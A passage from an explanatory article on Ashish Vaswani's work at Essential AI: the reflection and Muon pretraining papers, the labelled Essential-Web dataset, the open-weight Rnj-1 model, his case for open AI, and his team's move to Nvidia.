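In another test in the paper, the models read faulty reasoning about a mathematics problem and then generally assigned a higher probability to the matching wrong answer than to the right one. The gap narrowed during pretraining and almost disappeared in some copies of the largest model. The models had some ability to correct errors, but the preceding text usually influenced them more.

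The results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning creates reflection from nothing. Reinforcement learning could still make reflection far more frequent and useful, and the paper leaves open how that happens. Vaswani is listed last among the seven core contributors, and the list doesn't describe what each person did.

### Muon and the cost of pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* was about what a model learns from pretraining. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, published in May 2025, was about pretraining a model with less text and in less time.

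During training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error, or loss. These numbers form the gradient, which a rule called the optimizer uses to change the weights. The usual optimizer for language models was AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates the changes to all the weights in a matrix together.

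A small example shows the difference between AdamW and Muon. Suppose the gradient for a matrix of four weights has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying the input (1, 1) by it gives (4, 4), and multiplying (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the gradient affects the first pattern twice as strongly as the second. Apart from the step's overall size and sign, AdamW's first update has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). It turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) but (1, −1) into (0, 0), so it has no effect on the second pattern. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it affects both patterns equally.

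For a matrix of any size, the gradient G can be written as

G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain the patterns and Σ their strengths. Muon's update is UVᵀ, which amounts to setting every strength to 1. In practice Muon applies this to a running average of gradients. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so it uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication that bring the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.3. It also needs less memory than AdamW, because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

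Essential AI compared the two optimizers at different batch sizes. A batch is the text a model processes between updates. Larger batches let developers spread the work over more chips and finish sooner, but beyond some size the model learns less from each token. The team therefore measured how many tokens each optimizer needed to reach the same loss.

Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss. The tests covered models with 100 million to 4 billion weights and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon's relative advantage held steady or grew as batches became larger. In the most detailed comparison, the team trained models with 500 million weights at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. With Muon, a developer could reach a given loss sooner on the same number of chips, or in the same time on fewer chips.

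The saving in text corresponds to a small difference in the finished model. In one comparison between models of a billion weights, Muon's final loss was only 0.02 lower than AdamW's. Loss falls slowly late in training, so closing even a small gap can take many more tokens. The paper calls Muon a "drop-in replacement" for AdamW, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The largest models compared had 4 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, less than two thirds of the amount a common guideline recommends. The team also measured loss rather than performance on practical tasks.

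A second set of experiments covered the choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Trying 64 combinations on the largest model in these experiments, with 3.7 billion weights, would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours. An existing method, muP, adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width, so that good settings for a narrow network also work approximately for a wide one. Essential AI showed that muP works with Muon. It also proposed a "telescoping" search, which tries many settings on a small model and fewer, more closely spaced ones each time the width doubles. The grid shrank from 8 by 8 settings to 5 by 5 and then 3 by 3.

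Vaswani is one of five core contributors to the Muon paper. Three of the others, Ishaan Shah, Anthony Polloreno and Karl Stratos, are credited with contributing equally. The experiments ran on Google's chips, while those on reflection had used AMD's. Both companies had invested in Essential AI. Other researchers have continued to modify Muon, and *Muonᵖ* (2026), which proposes a variant of the optimizer, cites Essential AI's paper.

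## Open models, public views and the move to Nvidia, 2025 to 2026

Essential AI first planned to sell office software, but from June 2025 its main releases were a free collection of web text and a free language model. In the same months Vaswani began to advocate publicly for open AI development. A year later he and his team moved to Nvidia.

### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. They can use the model without sending any data to its developer, and can train it further for a special purpose. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and everyone else can only send requests to those computers.

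A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which texts the developer used. To reproduce a model or trace a mistake to its source, researchers also need the training data and training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore asks AI developers to describe their data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Initiative's requirements, and none met the one on data. However, Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

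### Essential-Web: labelling 23.6 billion pages

In June 2025 Essential AI released Essential-Web v1.0, which contains 24 trillion tokens of text from 23.6 billion web pages. The company took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added new labels to them. Earlier collections of this size offered little more than each page's address and a few quality scores, so someone who wanted only chemistry had to train a program to recognise it and then run that program over hundreds of millions of pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company's paper on the collection, describes how the labels reduce this work to a search.

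Each page has labels in twelve categories. The subject label works like a library code, in which 5 stands for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. Other labels record the type of page, the amount of reasoning in it, the education a reader needs, its technical correctness and any damage from extracting the text. To build a chemistry collection, a user writes a short database query that selects pages with the chemistry code, excludes advertisements and product listings, and keeps only pages with substantial reasoning. The company estimates that writing the query takes less than 15 minutes.

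The team first labelled about 105 million pages with a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This model was too slow for the whole collection, so the team trained a version with 0.5 billion weights to imitate it. The smaller size made labelling 3.6 times faster. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and removing the written instructions made it a further 1.4 times faster. Together, these changes raised the speed of one GPU from 1.4 pages a second to 70. The job still occupied 512 AMD chips for about a week, but it would have taken about a year at the large model's speed.

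To check the labels, the team compared them with those of two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used a variant of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of pages on which two labellers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of pages and chance would produce 20 percent, κ is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. On a random sample of pages, the large model averaged 0.74 and the small one 0.71. The small model did much worse than the large one on some categories, such as damage from text extraction, where κ fell from 0.74 to 0.27, but on technical correctness κ rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Since no human readers set the standard, these scores measure how consistently language models label pages rather than how often the labels are right.

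The evidence for the subject labels is stronger. The team picked 42 web addresses that people had judged to be almost entirely about mathematics. A search for the mathematics code found 97.6 percent of the pages at those addresses while keeping only about 0.5 percent of all pages. A simple classifier trained for comparison had to keep nearly half of the archive to find as many.

### Did the filtered text train better models?

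Essential AI trained models with 2.3 billion weights on 320 billion tokens, then trained each on another 80 billion tokens from a single collection and tested them all. The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated from the individual test scores in the paper. DCLM is a general web collection that another group filtered with a quality classifier.

| Subject | Essential-Web labels alone | Labels plus another group's classifier | Best specialist collection | DCLM |
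|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.9 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Computer code | 34.3 | 40.2 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Medicine | 37.0 | 40.4 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| Science and engineering | 29.1 | 34.5 | none tested | 27.7 |

The best evidence for the labels comes from mathematics. Data selected with them came close to FineMath, a collection made with two programs built to detect mathematics, without using any such program. In code and medicine, the labels alone did slightly worse than DCLM, and the large gains appeared only when the team also applied DCLM's classifier. The two methods seem to complement each other, since the combination beat both.

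The paper's summary reports gains over the previous best of 14.3 percent for code, 8.6 percent for medicine and 24.5 percent for science and engineering. All three were measured against DCLM, a general collection. The gain in code comes entirely from multiple-choice questions about computer science, where accuracy rose from 32 to 47 percent. Models trained on the different collections were about equally good at writing programs.

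### Rnj-1

Essential AI released its first language model, Rnj-1, in December 2025. The name is pronounced "range-1" and honours the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. According to *Rnj-1*, the description Essential AI published with the weights, the model has 8.3 billion weights and a design similar to that of Google's Gemma 3, which is a Transformer.

Rnj-1's pretraining used 8.4 trillion tokens. Another 380 billion extended the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, and a final 150 billion taught it to follow instructions. By the company's rule of thumb (six times weights times tokens), pretraining took about 4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly 18,000 times as many as the big Transformer of 2017. The team used the Muon optimizer throughout, with batches of 18 million tokens in pretraining. The results show that Muon can train a larger model, on far more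 text, than in the company's earlier tests, but not how much it saved, because there was no AdamW version to compare.

Rnj-1's most striking score was on SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real problems from software projects and checks whether its code changes pass the projects' tests. Rnj-1 solved 20.8 percent of the problems. Qwen 3 8B, a model of about the same size, solved 4.5 percent in Essential AI's own testing, according to The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*. Essential AI also reported that Rnj-1 beat a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights under the same conditions.

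These comparisons somewhat favoured Rnj-1 because Essential AI ran Qwen 3 8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and the larger GPT OSS 20B at its lowest reasoning setting. The company called Rnj-1 "an order of magnitude stronger" than models of its size on this test. Its score was less than five times that of Qwen 3 8B, though this was still a large lead for a model that can run on a laptop.

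Vaswani's working hypothesis is that models acquire most of their ability in pretraining and that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies it, according to Buteau's summary of a talk Vaswani gave for AMD, *Lessons from Ashish Vaswani*. The reflection paper had earlier suggested something similar, and The Decoder reports that Essential AI concentrated on pretraining for Rnj-1. The SWE-bench score is only weak support for the hypothesis because it comes from the instruction-trained version, and that training may account for part of the lead.

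Essential AI published both this version and the one from before instruction training under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The company kept the later training short so that others could specialise the model. It also reported that Rnj-1 tends to write code unprompted, is unreliable on facts, and sometimes identifies itself as another company's model. This misidentification may occur because its training text included the output of other models.

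The published description of Rnj-1 covers the training schedule in detail but gives little information about the data. It gives the amount of text and its origin on the web, but not whether Essential-Web was part of it. Rnj-1 is therefore an open-weight model in the narrow sense, although its developer had also released one of the largest open collections of training text.

Open-weight models have since become much stronger. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. Those open models are far larger than Rnj-1, which competed with models small enough to run on a personal computer. No company has offered Rnj-1 through the model marketplace OpenRouter since 23 July 2026, according to its page there, *Rnj 1 Instruct*, but anyone who has the weights can still run it.

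### Vaswani's case for openness

In the Rnj-1 announcement, which appeared under his name, Vaswani wrote that the long-term progress and fair distribution of AI "crucially depend on their development in the Open", as quoted on Essential AI's *Building Instruments of Intelligence*. He added that "a few stalwarts" were protecting the future of open-source AI in the United States. These statements combine arguments about science, power and national competition, which don't always support the same policy.

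The scientific argument for openness is that researchers advance faster when they can build on one another's work. Buteau reports that Vaswani credits open exchange with the Transformer's continuing development and worries that secrecy would slow everyone down. In a June 2025 interview with the Economic Times, he warned that the AI race could push companies to enlarge established designs and neglect riskier ideas. According to Telecom Live's *We would like to be DeepSeek in the West*, he also said that the pressure to make money from AI models was "difficult to ignore" and could eventually draw companies away from long-term research.

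His own career supports this. After Google published the Transformer, others applied it far beyond translation. Essential-Web likewise took several of its label categories from earlier open projects. But the argument mainly supports publishing methods and data. With weights alone, other researchers can study and adapt a model, but they learn much less about how to build a better one, so Essential-Web fits the argument better than Rnj-1 does.

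Vaswani worries that a few companies may end up with most of the capability. In the Economic Times interview he said that too little collaboration could widen inequality in access to AI, and he has argued elsewhere that people should be able to apply powerful models to their own problems. Free weights remove one barrier, but the largest models are still expensive to run, so a model that runs on a laptop fits his argument better than one that needs a data centre.

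The national argument appears in the interview's headline, "We would like to be DeepSeek in the West", which presents a Chinese company as an example to follow. DeepSeek had released the weights of some of the strongest models of early 2025. Essential AI described Rnj-1 as part of an effort to bring American open-source AI "at par with the best in the world", according to Aigazine's *Essential AI's 8B Rnj-1 model challenges larger competitors in STEM and coding*.

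This is in tension with the scientific argument, for which a model's nationality is irrelevant. Vaswani's team benefited directly from open Chinese models, using Qwen to produce the labels for Essential-Web and DeepSeek-V3 to insert the errors in the reflection experiments. Other American developers have also used such models. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the start-up used data from existing open models, including China's Kimi K2.5, for its first model, released in July 2026. Western open models have become more common since Vaswani wrote of a few stalwarts. Capelouto (2026) noted in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western companies released open models within about a week in early October 2026.

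### The objection from safety

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous use, it can block the user, change the model or switch it off. It can do none of these things once people have copied the weights. Safeguards are also easier to remove, because models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and anyone who has the weights can reverse this with more training. Essential AI invited users to train Rnj-1 further, but releasing weights so that a hospital can adapt a model to medicine also lets criminals adapt it for their own purposes.

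How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Rnj-1 was small, and stronger models were already available to download, so withholding it would have prevented little harm. The objection is stronger for an open model at the frontier, which Vaswani has said he wants to see. His arguments about scientific progress, access and national competition don't resolve it, because a release could bring all those benefits and still be impossible to recall.

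Vaswani's position on catastrophic risk and regulation is unclear. Buteau's list of about 60 lessons from Vaswani's papers, talks and interviews includes nothing on either subject. Buteau chose the lessons, however, so the omission doesn't show that Vaswani has no view or dismisses the risks. Meanwhile, in a letter introducing the September edition of the Mozilla report, the company's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it".

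### To Nvidia

In June 2026 Nvidia hired the Essential AI team, including Vaswani. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* called the deal an acqui-hire, meaning a deal to take on a start-up mainly for its staff. Around the same time, Vaswani's former collaborator Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and another, Barret Zoph, was leaving OpenAI for the second time. Axios described Shazeer's move as a real defection between laboratories, but the Essential AI deal as part of "the expected consolidation of startups". Amazon had hired Adept's remaining founders two years earlier, so larger companies have now absorbed the leadership of both start-ups that Vaswani co-founded.

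Axios did not report the price of the deal or Vaswani's job title at Nvidia. An acqui-hire can have a legal advantage for the buyer because it may avoid the lengthy review that a full purchase can bring. In October 2026, Nvidia was considering such a deal for another start-up, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). It is unknown whether the legal advantage influenced the arrangement with Essential AI.

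The most specific account of his new work comes from the journalist Sharon Goldman. According to a summary of her article *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* on the news aggregator Feedbagel, he was assigned to Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. The summary also quotes a line about AMD, Nvidia's rival in AI chips: "taking Ashish/Essential away from AMD was also a motivator".

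That motive is plausible. AMD was an investor in Essential AI, which had relied on its chips, and Vaswani had helped to promote them. He praised their "per device best-in-class performance" in AMD's *Partner quotes 2025* (2025) and gave a talk on training with them at an AMD developer event. But the evidence for the motive is one quoted line, and the word "also" in it implies that Nvidia had other reasons. Nvidia was an investor too, and Essential AI had never used only AMD's chips.

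Nemotron fits much of what Vaswani had argued for. NVIDIA (2026) describes the family as models for agentic systems, software that carries out tasks in several steps. Adept had also aimed to build such software. With Nemotron 3, Nvidia released training datasets and the environments it had used for reinforcement learning, according to MEA Tech Watch's *NVIDIA Debuts Nemotron 3 Family of Open Models*. Other researchers can learn more from such a release than from Rnj-1's weights alone.

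Vaswani's move to Nvidia fits less well with his concern about concentrated power. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give models away, because everyone who runs them needs chips and Nvidia is the largest supplier. Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that the company urged customers to "own your own intelligence" when it launched Nemotron 4 Super in December 2026. Customers who own a copy of the model may still depend on one company for the hardware. The launch came within six months of Vaswani's arrival, and it is unclear whether he worked on the model.
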